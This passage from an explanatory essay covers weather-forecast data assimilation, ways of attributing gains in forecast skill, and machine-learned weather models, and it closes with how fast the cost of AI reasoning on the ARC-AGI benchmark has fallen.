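More computing cannot remove this limit, because two slightly different starting states lead to different weather even if the computer simulates both perfectly. But computing can help to estimate the starting state and to run the ensembles that show how quickly forecasts are diverging on a given day. Predictability varies widely from day to day. Bengtsson reports that half of ECMWF's forecasts for Europe in early 1998 were still useful after seven days, but the worst 5 percent failed after four and the best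 5 percent lasted more than ten.

### Combining a forecast with an observation

Data assimilation combines the previous forecast with new observations, and a single number is enough to show how. Suppose a short forecast gives 10 degrees for a town, with an error variance of 4, and a thermometer there reads 12 degrees, with an error variance of 1. The typical errors are then 2 degrees and 1 degree. The best estimate starts from the forecast and moves part of the way towards the observation:

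weight = 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8

estimate = 10 + 0.8 × (12 − 10) = 11.6 degrees

error variance = (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8

The combined estimate is better than either source alone, so even a mediocre forecast improves the estimate from a good thermometer. The same is true of the real system. Simmons and Hollingsworth estimated that ECMWF's starting maps for the winter of 2000–01 had a typical error of about 7 metres in the northern hemisphere, compared with about 10 metres for a single balloon measurement.

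This works only if the variances are right and the errors are independent and average to zero. Giving both sources equal weight would produce an estimate of 11 degrees with an error variance of 1.25, which is worse than using the thermometer alone. If the thermometer always read 2 degrees too high, the estimate would be 1.6 degrees too high on average, and the bias could not be detected from the calculation.

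Weather services repeat the process every few hours, starting each short forecast from the latest estimate. Suppose that the error variance doubles between readings and that flaws in the model add another 0.5. The variance of 0.8 grows to 2.1, the next reading cuts it to 0.68, and after several rounds it settles at 0.64. With a better model that adds only 0.1, it settles at 0.54. The better model has produced a better starting state with the same thermometer. This makes it hard to tell later whether a good forecast is due to the model or the starting state.

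### The general formula

Lynch gives the size of ECMWF's model as about a billion numbers. The update has the same form as before:

*x*ᵃ = *x*ᵇ + K(*y* − H*x*ᵇ), with K = BHᵀ(R + HBHᵀ)⁻¹.

- *x*ᵇ is the background, the complete set of values from the short forecast, and *x*ᵃ is the analysis, the corrected set.
- *y* is the list of observations.
- H converts model values into what the instruments should measure, for example by estimating the temperature at a station that lies between grid points.
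- B contains the variances of the background errors and their covariances, which measure how far errors in different places or quantities tend to occur together. R contains the same information for the observations.
- K is the gain, which plays the part of the weight of 0.8.
- ᵀ means swapping the rows and columns of a table of numbers, and ⁻¹ is the equivalent of dividing by it.

For the single town, H is 1, B is 4 and R is 1, so K is 0.8.

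The covariances in B allow an observation to correct the forecast for places where nobody measured anything. Suppose a second town has no thermometer, but its forecast errors have a covariance of 2 with those of the first. The weight for the second town is 2 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.4, so the first town's reading of 12 degrees raises the second town's estimate by 0.8 degrees. In the same way, a pressure observation can correct the wind forecast.

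For a model with a billion values, B would have a billion times a billion entries, far too many to measure or store. Much of the history of data assimilation is about finding usable approximations to B.

### From successive correction to hybrid methods

The Stockholm system of 1955 replaced the hand-drawn map with one the computer made by *successive correction*. The computer started from a first guess, adjusted the values at nearby grid points towards each observation, making smaller changes further away, and repeated the process to refine the map. The size of each correction depended mainly on distance, and the method made little use of what was known about the errors.

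*Optimum interpolation* used the weights from the formula above. It could allow for the accuracy of different instruments, avoid giving too much weight to a cluster of stations, and use one quantity to correct another. The full calculation was too large for the computers of the time, so weather services solved it area by area, using a limited selection of observations for each.

*3D-Var*, short for three-dimensional variational assimilation, looks for the state of the whole atmosphere that minimises a cost:

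J(*x*) = ½(*x* − *x*ᵇ)ᵀB⁻¹(*x* − *x*ᵇ) + ½(*y* − H*x*)ᵀR⁻¹(*y* − H*x*).

The first term penalizes departures from the background and the second departures from the observations. For the single town, the sum is (*x* − 10)²/8 + (12 − *x*)²/2. It is 2 at 10 degrees and 0.5 at 12, and reaches its minimum of 0.4 at 11.6, the same answer as before. The computer can search for the minimum step by step, without calculating K. 3D-Var could therefore use all the observations at once, including those with a complicated relation to the model's quantities, such as radiation measured from space.

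Both optimum interpolation and 3D-Var treated all the observations in a window of typically six hours as if they came from the same moment. In six hours a storm moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels 300 kilometres. *4D-Var* adds the time dimension by looking for the starting state whose *forecast* best fits the observations throughout the window:

J(*x*₀) = ½(*x*₀ − *x*ᵇ)ᵀB⁻¹(*x*₀ − *x*ᵇ) + ½ Σ (*y*ₙ − Hₙ*x*ₙ)ᵀRₙ⁻¹(*y*ₙ − Hₙ*x*ₙ), with *x*ₙ = Mₙ(*x*₀).

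- *x*₀ is the state at the start of the window, which the computer adjusts, and *x*ᵇ is now the background for that time.
- *n* numbers the observation times from 0 to N, and Σ means adding up the terms for all of them.
- Mₙ is the forecast model, run from the start of the window to time *n*, and *x*ₙ is the state it gives.
- *y*ₙ, Hₙ and Rₙ are the observations at time *n*, the conversion from model values to measurements, and the observation errors.

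The computer runs the model through the time window and measures how far the forecast differs from the observations. It then runs a companion program, the adjoint, backwards in time to find how each starting value should change, and repeats the cycle. Because the forecast must fit observations at several times, 4D-Var can infer things that nobody measured directly. If a satellite detects a patch of moist air at nine o'clock and again 150 kilometres further east at noon, a west wind of about 50 kilometres an hour will improve the fit.

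ECMWF put 4D-Var into service in November 1997, after more than ten years of development. According to Bauer and colleagues, Météo-France followed in 2000, the Met Office in 2004, the Japanese and Canadian services in 2005 and the US Naval Research Laboratory in 2009. The method needs a lot of computing. In 2015, ECMWF's version ran about 100 iterations over each 12-hour window. Modellers also had to write the adjoint of a very large program and keep it up to date.

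*Ensemble* and *hybrid* methods improve B, the estimate of background errors. Earlier systems relied largely on average errors, but a forecast is much less certain near a fast-growing storm than in settled weather. If the observation's error variance is 1, raising the background's from 1 to 9 increases the observation's weight from 0.5 to 0.9. Weather services estimate these differences by running several assimilations with slightly altered observations and models, then measuring the spread of the results. Hybrid systems combine this estimate with the long-term average. *Dependence on initial conditions versus model formulations for medium-range forecast error variations* (Magnusson, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes ECMWF's version, which had 25 such assimilations, and a hybrid system at NCEP.

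### Why satellites disappointed at first

The observing system improved greatly around 1979, when an international experiment observed the whole globe with balloons, aircraft, ocean buoys and satellites. Satellites should have helped the southern hemisphere most, because it is mostly ocean and has few balloon stations. Yet Simmons and Hollingsworth report that in the early 1980s, ECMWF's three-day forecasts for the southern hemisphere were only a little better than its five-day forecasts for the northern hemisphere. In northern hemisphere trials, satellite soundings often added little and sometimes made the forecasts worse.

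Part of the trouble was that satellites measure radiances, the strength of radiation at particular wavelengths, rather than temperature itself. Each radiance depends on the temperature of a layer of air several kilometres thick, so many temperature profiles give the same radiances. The early practice was to choose one profile with the help of a statistical guess, a step called retrieval, and then treat the result like a lower-quality balloon sounding.

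The retrieved profile therefore contained detail that came from the guess rather than the satellite. Its errors were also similar over large areas. If ten profiles have independent errors with a variance of 4, their average has an error variance of 0.4, but if all ten share the same error, the variance is still 4. An assimilation system that assumes independence will therefore give the satellite data far too much weight. In the north, where balloon data had already made the background accurate, this could easily make the analysis worse. For example, if the background has an error variance of 1 and the retrieval has a true error variance of 4, weighting them equally gives an analysis error variance of 1.25, which is worse than using the background alone.

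Variational methods made it practical to skip the retrieval. H calculates the radiances the satellite would measure if the background were right, and the system corrects the background to reduce the difference between the calculated and measured radiances. The background supplies the fine vertical detail, and the satellite data change only what they contain information about. ECMWF added raw microwave radiances to its system in the years after it introduced 4D-Var. Between 1996–97 and 2000–01, its typical one-day error fell from 13.4 to 9.1 metres in the northern hemisphere and from 19.7 to 10.7 metres in the southern.

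Much of the information had been in the archive all along. Simmons and Hollingsworth compare one-day forecasts for 1989 made with different systems. In the southern hemisphere the original forecasts had a typical error of 22.0 metres. A system similar to the one in use in 1995 did no better, but one with many of the improvements of the next five years cut the error to 16.5 metres. That is about half of the way to the 10.7 metres of 2000–01, with observations from 1989. (The newer system also had a more complete collection of balloon and surface reports, so the satellites can't take all the credit.)

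Some data went unused for even longer. An infrared instrument on the Nimbus-4 satellite took measurements from April 1970 to January 1971. Bell (2026), in *Reanalysis methods at ECMWF*, reports that adding them to a modern system significantly improved its results for 1970 in the southern hemisphere and the stratosphere.

A system that uses radiances directly has to estimate and remove the satellite instruments' systematic errors. It can do this only if a more reliable measurement shows whether the instrument or the model is wrong. For the early 2000s, there were too few such measurements in the lower stratosphere, where ECMWF's model was too cold. Bell describes how the correction assigned part of the model's error to the satellites, which left the estimated temperatures too low.

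### What the skill record can attribute

Meteorologists usually track long-term skill with the anomaly correlation, which compares forecast and observed departures from what is normal for the time of year. A score of 1 is perfect, and a forecast counts as useful down to about 0.6. By this measure, Bauer and colleagues found that the gain of about a day per decade holds for forecasts three to ten days ahead. ThatsMaths' *Joining Forces to Improve Weather Forecasts* (2024) reports a consistent gain, with seven-day forecasts now about as accurate as five-day forecasts were in 2000 and three-day forecasts were in 1980.

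Like the comparison with computing power, this record cannot show why forecasts improved. It is also affected by changes in the weather, which is easier to predict in some years than others. ECMWF once had to investigate why gains in its skill record had paused even though its tests of each new version had shown improvements.

**Comparing the hemispheres** removes some of these problems, because the same model and computer produce both forecasts. By 2001, forecasts for the southern hemisphere had almost caught up with those for the northern, which Bauer and colleagues attribute to using satellite data through variational methods. Their explanation is convincing because a faster computer alone would be expected to help both hemispheres. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the satellite data from that of the methods that made the data useful, and it doesn't capture anything that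 improved both hemispheres equally.

It probably understates the southern gain as well, because old southern forecasts looked better than they were. Weather services usually check a forecast against their own later analysis, and where observations are scarce, that analysis is mostly another forecast by the same model. *Global observations and forecast skill* (Bengtsson, Hodges and Froude, 2005) points out that with no observations at all, every forecast would appear perfect.

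In **data-denial experiments**, researchers remove some of the observations and rerun the forecasts. Bengtsson and colleagues did this with a modern ECMWF system, making 360 seven-day forecasts for the winter of 1990–91 from each set of observations. The table compares the results with those from the full set.

| Observations kept | Northern hemisphere | Southern hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| Surface, balloons and aircraft | About 6 hours of range lost | Starting error as large as the full system's after 3.5 days |
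| Satellites and surface pressure | About 24 hours lost | About 12 hours lost |
| Surface only | Starting error as large as the full system's after 6 days | Little skill |

Satellites were indispensable in the south, while balloons and aircraft mattered more in the north. In the northern hemisphere, the loss was 6 hours without satellites and 24 hours without balloons and aircraft. These add up to 30 hours, but removing both sources together led to a loss of about six days, because each could largely replace the other. The separate losses therefore don't show each source's share of the credit. A data-denial experiment measures what an observation adds to everything else in the system, and that contribution changes when the rest of the system changes. The experiment may also exaggerate some losses, because the assimilation system had not been tuned for so few observations.

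Re-forecasts of past decades use the old observations with a different forecasting system. They start from a reanalysis, as Lynch's reconstruction of the ENIAC forecasts did. Bengtsson gives anomaly correlations for American five-day forecasts in the northern hemisphere.

| Year of the observations | With the system of that year | With a 1995 system |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 1980 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
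| 1990 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The observations of 1972 were good enough for much better forecasts than anyone could make from them at the time. The newer system could have delivered 0.25 of the total gain of 0.35 between 1972 and 1990 with the 1972 observations alone.

Bengtsson concludes that the improvement since 1979 came from better forecasting systems, not better observations. ECMWF's figures support this, because its 1995 system scored 0.8 with observations from both 1980 and the 1990s. The American figures support it less well, because the score rose by 0.10 between 1980 and 1990 even with the system fixed, out of an actual rise of 0.25. That 0.10 could be due to better observations or to easier weather. The conclusion covers only the northern hemisphere. In the southern hemisphere before 1979, there were too few observations even for a modern system.

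ERA5, ECMWF's current reanalysis, makes the southern problem clear. Hersbach (2023), in *ERA5 reanalysis now available from 1940*, explains that it uses the forecasting system of 2016 throughout, at a lower resolution. According to *The ERA5 global reanalysis from 1940 to 2022*, the number of observations it uses rises from 17,000 a day in 1940 to 25 million in 2022. Even so, it gives a generally reliable picture of northern weather from the early 1940s. In the southern hemisphere, ECMWF (2023) reports, the skill of forecasts that start from ERA5 drops dramatically before 1979 for lack of satellite data. (Developers also train AI weather models on ERA5, and its successor, ERA6, is in production. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, in *ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, expect to publish the first data towards the end of 2027.)

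A re-forecast can separate the effect of the observations from that of the forecasting system, but not the effects of the model, its resolution and the assimilation method from one another. It may also make the old observations look more useful than they were at the time, because a reanalysis can use reports that arrived too late for the original forecast or that people recovered from paper records decades later.

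Magnusson and colleagues tested the effect of **exchanging starting states between models**. For 73 starting dates between August 2015 and August 2016, they ran an American research model from both ECMWF's and NCEP's starting states. Over five to seven days, the forecasts started from ECMWF's state were significantly better in both hemispheres than those started from NCEP's, and about as good as ECMWF's own forecasts. In that year, ECMWF's advantage over NCEP in average error came mainly from its starting states. The model mattered more for systematic errors, such as pressure surfaces that were consistently too low.

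However, ECMWF's model had helped produce those starting states. As in the town example, a better model leaves smaller errors after each round of assimilation, and in this experiment that benefit counts as part of the starting state. The experiment also compares two centres in one year, and the difference between them need not have the same cause as the improvement over several decades.

Two accounts of research on that longer period differ in emphasis. Källén and Magnusson's 2013 conference abstract, *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system*, attributes ECMWF's progress over 30 years mainly to model improvements, with a large contribution from better starting states around 2000 and a smaller one from new observations. Magnusson and colleagues later summarised the pair's published study as finding similar contributions from the model and the starting states.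 In either account, new observations after 1979 seem to have contributed less in the northern hemisphere than learning to use the existing ones. Because a better model also helps produce better starting states, exact percentages for the rest would depend on where the analyst draws the line between the two.

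## Checking the lesson against machine-learned weather forecasts

Since 2022, weather forecasting has gone from demonstration to daily operation a second time, with models that learn from past weather instead of solving physical equations. This second transition is a test of the account so far. If much of the first lag was spent gathering observations, assimilating them and building institutions, machine-learned forecasts should have needed less time, because they could use all of these from the start.

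### Three years from demonstration to operation

The new models are neural networks, programs with many adjustable numbers that a training procedure sets from examples. McNally, Alexe and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful weather predictions from observations alone*, trace the breakthrough to 2022. Early that year, Ryan Keisler showed that a network could learn from ECMWF's reanalysis to forecast global weather. In December, Google DeepMind introduced GraphCast, which seemed about as accurate as the best physics-based models. FourCastNet, from the chip maker NVIDIA, and Pangu-Weather, from the Chinese company Huawei, appeared around the same time.

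ECMWF began running its own model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), four times a day as an experiment in October 2023, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). A single-forecast version became operational in February 2025, and a 51-member ensemble followed on 1 July. In December 2025 the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the parent agency of the National Weather Service, deployed a single-forecast model, an ensemble and a hybrid with physics-based members, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's latest model, which also runs operationally.

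| Milestone | Physics-based forecasts | Machine-learned forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Spring 1950 | Early 2022 |
| Routine operation | 1954–55 (after 4–5 years) | February 2025 (after 3 years) |
| As good as the existing method on the main scores | About 1960 (after 10 years) | Around the end of 2022 (after about 1 year) |
| Relied on in place of the existing method | 1958–60 (after 8–10 years) | Not yet established |

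Machine-learned forecasts took only a little less time than the first numerical forecasts to go from demonstration to routine operation, but they caught up with the older method much faster. The forecasts the Americans launched in 1955 were worse than manual ones, whereas the model ECMWF launched already beat its physics-based one on many measures. Of the three years from demonstration to launch, about ten months passed between Keisler's result and GraphCast, and another ten before ECMWF's experimental runs. The longest stage was ECMWF's own trial, which lasted the remaining sixteen months.

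Whether the new forecasts count as usable depends on the last row. ECMWF runs AIFS alongside its physics-based model, and ECMWF (2025) called the physics-based ensemble "indispensable" for high-resolution fields. Europe's flood-forecasting service now includes AIFS in its operational forecasts, but shows them together with the physics-based ensemble. People clearly use the new forecasts, but there is much less evidence that they have stopped using the old ones.

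### Learning a six-hour step

AIFS takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and gives the state six hours from now:

*x*(*t* + 6 h) = F(*x*(*t*), *x*(*t* − 6 h); θ).

Here *x* is the full set of values on the grid (wind, temperature, humidity and so on), F is the network and θ is its adjustable numbers. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) describes how ECMWF trains the network in two stages. In the first stage, the network forecasts only six hours ahead, starting from states in the ERA5 reanalysis from 1979 onwards. The training program compares each forecast with the ERA5 values for that time and adjusts θ to reduce the error. In the second stage, the network uses its own forecast as the next starting point, up to 12 times in a row, so that training also reduces the errors that build up over three days.

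To make a ten-day forecast, the trained network repeats the step 40 times. ECMWF's physics-based model of 1991 needed 960 steps of 15 minutes. The network does not solve the equations of motion, so the time-step limits that shaped decades of numerical work don't apply to it.

### What the models cost

Training one of these models costs little. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, GenCast, Google DeepMind's ensemble model, took five days to train on 32 specialised chips. That is 3,840 chip-hours, or about $19,000 at an assumed price of $5 an hour, excluding failed runs, salaries and the reanalysis. One GenCast forecast takes eight minutes on one chip, while leading physics-based systems need a whole supercomputer for hours. A 50-member ensemble would take about 6.7 chip-hours, so training used about as much computing as running such an ensemble four times a day for five months.

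Developers report widely varying savings in time, energy and computing power. NVIDIA estimated that FourCastNet may be up to 45,000 times faster than ECMWF's physics-based model and use 12,000 times less energy, though Shenolikar, Ruti and Chung (Eos, 2025) call such comparisons imperfect. ECMWF reports that its AIFS ensemble is more than 10 times faster than the physics-based one and uses about 1,000 times less energy. NOAA's single-forecast model needs up to 99.7 percent less computing power, a factor of about 330, according to CDO Magazine (2026). But its ensemble needs 9 percent of the computing power of the physics-based one, a factor of only 11, according to figures in ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026).

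Some of the thousandfold saving comes from the AIFS ensemble's coarser grid, which has a spacing of 31 kilometres, compared with 9 for the physics-based ensemble. By the rule that work grows with the cube of the resolution, a physics-based forecast at 31 kilometres would need only about a fortieth of the computing, which would shrink the saving to about 24-fold. AIFS also has 13 levels instead of 137, and adjusting for that would remove most of the remaining saving.

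AIFS matches or beats the 9-kilometre model on many scores, whereas a physics-based model with a grid as coarse as AIFS's would give much worse forecasts. The thousandfold figure is therefore still roughly right for the fall in the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance on those scores. The cost of producing a wind field with 9-kilometre detail has not fallen, because AIFS does not produce one.

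The saving also applies only to the forecast step, and users still have to wait for the starting state. Rasp and colleagues assume that a WeatherNext 3 forecast becomes available seven hours after its nominal starting time. Six of those hours are spent waiting for the input data, and at most one is spent running the model and delivering the result. In the American timetable of 1955, collecting and preparing the observations took six of the seven and a half hours.

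### How good the forecasts are

Learned models beat physics-based models on standard scores. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* that GraphCast beat ECMWF's main physics-based forecast on 90 percent of 1,380 targets, such as temperature at a certain height three days ahead, and that GenCast beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97.2 percent of 1,320. In slides for its 2026 users' meeting, ECMWF (2026) compared the gain in skill from AIFS to about ten years of research and development. NOAA's early results show an extra 18 to 24 hours of useful range, equivalent to 7.5 to 10 years of progress at the historical rate of a day per decade.

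Progress has continued since. According to Rasp and colleagues, WeatherNext 3 gained about six hours of range over Google's previous model, which is a little more than a year older. At the historical rate, the gain would have been less than three hours. In live forecasts from 1 July to 11 August 2026, WeatherNext 3 was about 10 percent better than the current AIFS ensemble for the upper air in the first week. Google ran this test itself, and six summer weeks are a small sample, but both systems were forecasting in real time.

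AIFS did less well in an outside test. In *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, Kocsis and Baran (2026) compared ECMWF's operational AIFS and physics-based ensemble forecasts of wind near the ground with readings from 9,246 weather stations between July and November 2025. The physics-based forecasts were substantially better at every range up to 15 days. A statistical correction based on past errors shrank the gap, which then remained significant mostly at short range. Much of the deficit was therefore a consistent error that a user could remove, perhaps because a 31-kilometre grid represents local terrain poorly. Many tests score learned models against ERA5, on which they trained, instead of station readings, and Messori and colleagues warn that this can favour the models. Training on station readings can help learned models forecast conditions at stations. WeatherNext 3, which is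 trained this way, had errors up to 40 percent lower than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for short-range temperature at stations absent from its training data.

**Smoothed fields.** Suppose that 10 millimetres of rain will fall on one of two neighbouring towns, each equally likely. A forecast that gives all the rain to one town has a total squared error of 0 if it is right and 10² + 10² = 200 if it is wrong, or 100 on average. A forecast of 5 millimetres for both towns is never right, but it scores better because its total squared error is always 5² + 5² = 50. A network trained to minimise squared error will therefore blur its forecasts more as uncertainty grows.

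Ensembles can avoid the problem if training uses a different score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For a single town it is

CRPS = average of |X − *y*| − ½ × average of |X − X′|,

where *y* is the observed rainfall and X and X′ are the forecasts of two ensemble members picked at random. Lower is better. If every member forecasts 5 millimetres, the score is 5. If half of them forecast 10 millimetres and the other half none, it is 5 − ½ × 5 = 2.5, whichever town gets the rain. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) reports that training with a version of this score produced an ensemble that did not smooth its forecasts.

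ECMWF had to choose between more detail and better error scores for the single-forecast version of the AIFS. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* that the May 2026 version smooths less, so it scores slightly worse on the usual error measures, but they consider it the more useful forecast.

**Record-breaking extremes.** The best evidence is a study by Zhang and colleagues, described by Messori and colleagues. It looked at places where the weather in 2018 and 2020 broke records from the models' training period. In 2020 alone, the grid had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The learned models did better when all days were counted, but ECMWF's physics-based model beat GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and the Chinese model FuXi on the record-breaking cases at nearly all lead times. The learned models tended to forecast values that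 were too mild, and their errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin.

However, weather that breaks a local record is not necessarily new to a global model. GraphCast and AIFS forecast the Dubai rainstorm of 2024 up to eight days ahead, although it brought about twice as much rain as anything in the region's training data. Messori and colleagues cite the explanation that the networks had learned from similar storms elsewhere. This is plausible, and it suggests that the models have trouble with weather that has no close parallel anywhere in the training data.

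**Rainfall and storm strength.** For the July 2021 rainstorm in the Chinese province of Henan, GraphCast placed the rain more accurately than ECMWF's physics-based model but underestimated how much fell. Learned models similarly forecast the tracks of tropical cyclones very well but often make the storms too weak. The newest results don't show how well learned models forecast heavy rain, because Rasp and colleagues tested WeatherNext 3 only on amounts up to 4 millimetres in six hours, and very few cases exceed that.

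Combining learned and physics-based models improves forecasts. In early tests, NOAA's hybrid ensemble, which pools 31 learned forecasts with 31 physics-based ones, consistently beat either set alone. The learned model has therefore not made the physics-based one redundant.

### Why the new method caught up so quickly

The learned models used resources that had taken the first lag and several later decades to build. The clearest example is the initial conditions, which AIFS shares with ECMWF's physics-based model. ECMWF produces them with 4D-Var from about 60 million observations. Unlike the hand-drawn maps of 1950, ECMWF's analysis was already automatic and arrived every six hours.

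AIFS depends closely on ECMWF's analysis, as an upgrade in May 2026 showed. ECMWF improved its data assimilation, which made the analysis more accurate, but the old version of AIFS made worse forecasts when it started from the new analysis. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that temperature errors rose by up to 20 percent. Retraining AIFS on a few months of the new data largely fixed this, except in the Arctic.

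The archive mattered at least as much. *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, April 2026) lists nine learned models with different designs, all built on ERA5 and all with about the same skill. Their shared training data is a likely reason for the similar results. The archive also made testing easy. The ENIAC group had four cases and no reference score, while the makers of GraphCast could check years of past forecasts against a strong physics-based competitor, using scores that meteorologists already accepted. Finally, ECMWF had users in 35 countries and a system for delivering forecasts to them around the clock.

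Other explanations fit the same facts. By 2022 the AI industry had developed powerful chips and network designs for other purposes, and wealthy companies were willing to apply them to weather. With only one case, we can't tell how much this helped and how much the meteorologists did. The comparison also isn't independent of the first one, since both concern the same field and some of the same institutions. The episode supports the claim that a capability can spread fast when its other inputs are ready. But the new forecasts were cheap to run from the beginning, so the episode doesn't show how long an expensive capability takes to become cheap.

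### Where to start the clock

The second lag was arguably long. Shenolikar, Ruti and Chung write that scientists had experimented with machine learning since the 1970s, but that a lack of computing power and data at first kept it little more than a novelty in weather forecasting. They write that forecasters' interest picked up in the late 1990s. Counting from then, machine learning took more than 25 years to reach operational use. The lag is six years if counted from 2019, when Scher and Messori showed that a neural network could imitate a simple three-variable system that Lorenz had devised in 1963, although it did very poorly on any part of the system missing from its training data.

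| Start of the clock | Years to operation in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Late 1990s: forecasters' interest grows | More than 25 |
| 2019: network imitates Lorenz's simple system | 6 |
| Early 2022: network forecasts global weather from reanalysis | 3 |

If the capability is forecasting global weather with a learned model, 2022 is the right starting date, because the earlier work did not do that. To be consistent, anyone who dates machine-learned forecasting from the early experiments should date numerical weather prediction from Richardson's failed forecast of 1922, which makes its lag to routine American forecasts 33 years.

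The objection does contain an important point, that a lag can be short because the demonstration came late. AIFS developers found that training on data from 1993 to 2022 worked almost as well as starting in 1979, so about 30 years of data seem to be enough. Satellites had covered the globe for that long by about 2009. But ERA5, which relies on a forecasting system from 2016, did not exist then, and neither did today's chips and networks. By the time anyone could demonstrate the method, nearly everything needed to run it as a service was in place. When numerical weather prediction was demonstrated in 1950, most of what a service needed had yet to be built.

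### Replacing data assimilation as well

Some researchers are now trying to do without the inherited starting state, which is a harder test. Their end-to-end systems go directly from raw observations to a forecast. One of them, Aardvark Weather, uses separate networks to turn observations into a gridded state, step that state forward and produce the final forecast. Anyone can download its trained networks and data. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) builds on Aardvark.

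The potential gain is large. ERA5 assimilates less than 5 percent of the available observations, and Boucher and colleagues cite an estimate that better starting states could add four to five days of useful range, compared with one to two from better models. But learning to assimilate has proved difficult. According to *FuXiWeather2* (2026), the starting states of earlier neural systems had errors comparable to those of a 36-hour operational forecast, which means those systems started about a day and a half behind. The paper presents a system meant to close this gap.

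ECMWF's version, GraphDOP, trains on past observations to predict later ones and uses no reanalysis. *GraphDOP* (2024) reported skilful forecasts up to five days ahead. An update by Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, *AI-DOP*, compared it with the physics-based model at the same resolution for June 2022. Over the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, GraphDOP's short-range temperature forecasts near the ground had a typical error of 1.8 degrees, against 2.4 for the physics-based model, and it stayed more accurate until the fourth day. Higher in the atmosphere, the two were about equally accurate for the first day or so, after which GraphDOP's errors grew faster. It also did worse in winter.

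A prototype now runs every day and delivers its forecast ten minutes after the last observations arrive, so it is already fast enough. Boucher and colleagues list problems that remain, such as handling instrument failures, adding a new satellite absent from the network's training data, and correcting systematic errors. Operators of assimilation systems have all had to deal with these problems. Google's WeatherNext 3 takes in satellite images every hour, and the fresher data extend its range by two to three hours, but it still needs a conventional analysis to start from.

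None of this is close to replacing 4D-Var. ECMWF's 2026 slides describe standalone machine-learning systems as "not yet operationally proven" and give a target date for the next version of AIFS but none for an observation-driven service. GraphCast's first results took 26 months to lead to an operational system at ECMWF, and two years have passed since GraphDOP's, so GraphDOP is not late by that standard. But GraphCast could already compete with the best physics-based forecasts when it appeared, while GraphDOP still trails them in the upper air beyond the first day or two.

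## Measuring how fast an AI capability gets cheaper

Unlike learned weather models, inference-time reasoning can show how fast an expensive capability gets cheaper, because one of its best-known early results cost thousands of dollars per question.

### One puzzle test, a year apart

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few examples of how one grid changes into another, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In December 2024 ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 model on 100 unpublished puzzles. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) describes two runs. With six attempts at each puzzle, o3 solved 75.7 percent of them at an estimated $27 per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, and about 172 times as much computation, it solved 87.5 percent at an estimated $4,560 per puzzle.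 People did the puzzles for about $5 each.

A year later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported a score of 90.5 percent for GPT-5.2 Pro and a roughly 390-fold fall in cost since the o3 preview. The new model cost $11.64 a puzzle, still more than twice the cost of a person. The table also includes two Google models, with figures from *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025).

| System | Date | Score | Estimated cost per puzzle |
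|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 6 attempts | December 2024 | 75.7% | $27 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 75% | $0.49 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | November 2025 | 87.5% | $44 (provisional) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 |

The saving came entirely from using fewer tokens. In its larger run, o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and used about 57 million tokens, or roughly 56,000 per attempt. GPT-5.2 Pro scored higher at $11.64 per puzzle. At OpenAI's price of $168 per million output tokens, that pays for at most 69,000 tokens, little more than o3 used in one attempt. Tokens per puzzle therefore fell more than 800-fold, while the price per token roughly doubled from the $80 per million assumed for o3.

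The 390-fold figure depends on a price that nobody paid. OpenAI never sold the preview, and the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model. ARC Prize multiplied the preview's tokens by the price of a later model, o3-pro. It had previously used the price of o1-pro, and one row of its results still implies that older rate of about $600 per million tokens. At that rate the larger run would have cost about $34,000 a puzzle, and the fall would have been about 2,900-fold. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, quote about $3,000 a puzzle, which would make it about 260-fold. (This is the computer scientist Jayson Lynch, not the meteorologist.)

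The choice of starting point matters just as much. The extra 1,018 attempts raised o3's score by only 12 percentage points, so the larger run used the model very inefficiently. At a score of about 75 percent, the cost fell from $27 to $0.49 in eleven months, or about 54-fold. At exactly 87.5 percent, it fell about 100-fold over the same period, if the provisional figure for Gemini 3 Deep Think is right. Both reductions are very large, but someone who extrapolated from the 390-fold figure would expect far too steep a decline.

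Newer models may also have been trained on more material about the benchmark. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the benchmark's colours in its reasoning, although its instructions mentioned neither the benchmark nor colours. The model was given only grids of numbers but correctly matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, so its training data must have contained a good deal of material about these puzzles. Chollet and colleagues think this helps models solve them but cannot say by how much. The o3 preview had a similar advantage, since OpenAI had trained it on 75 percent of the public training puzzles.

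### Three ways to measure the trend

Two results on one benchmark are too few to establish a trend. Three studies from 2026 each cover many models, but their main estimates of the yearly fall in cost range from less than twofold to 13-fold.

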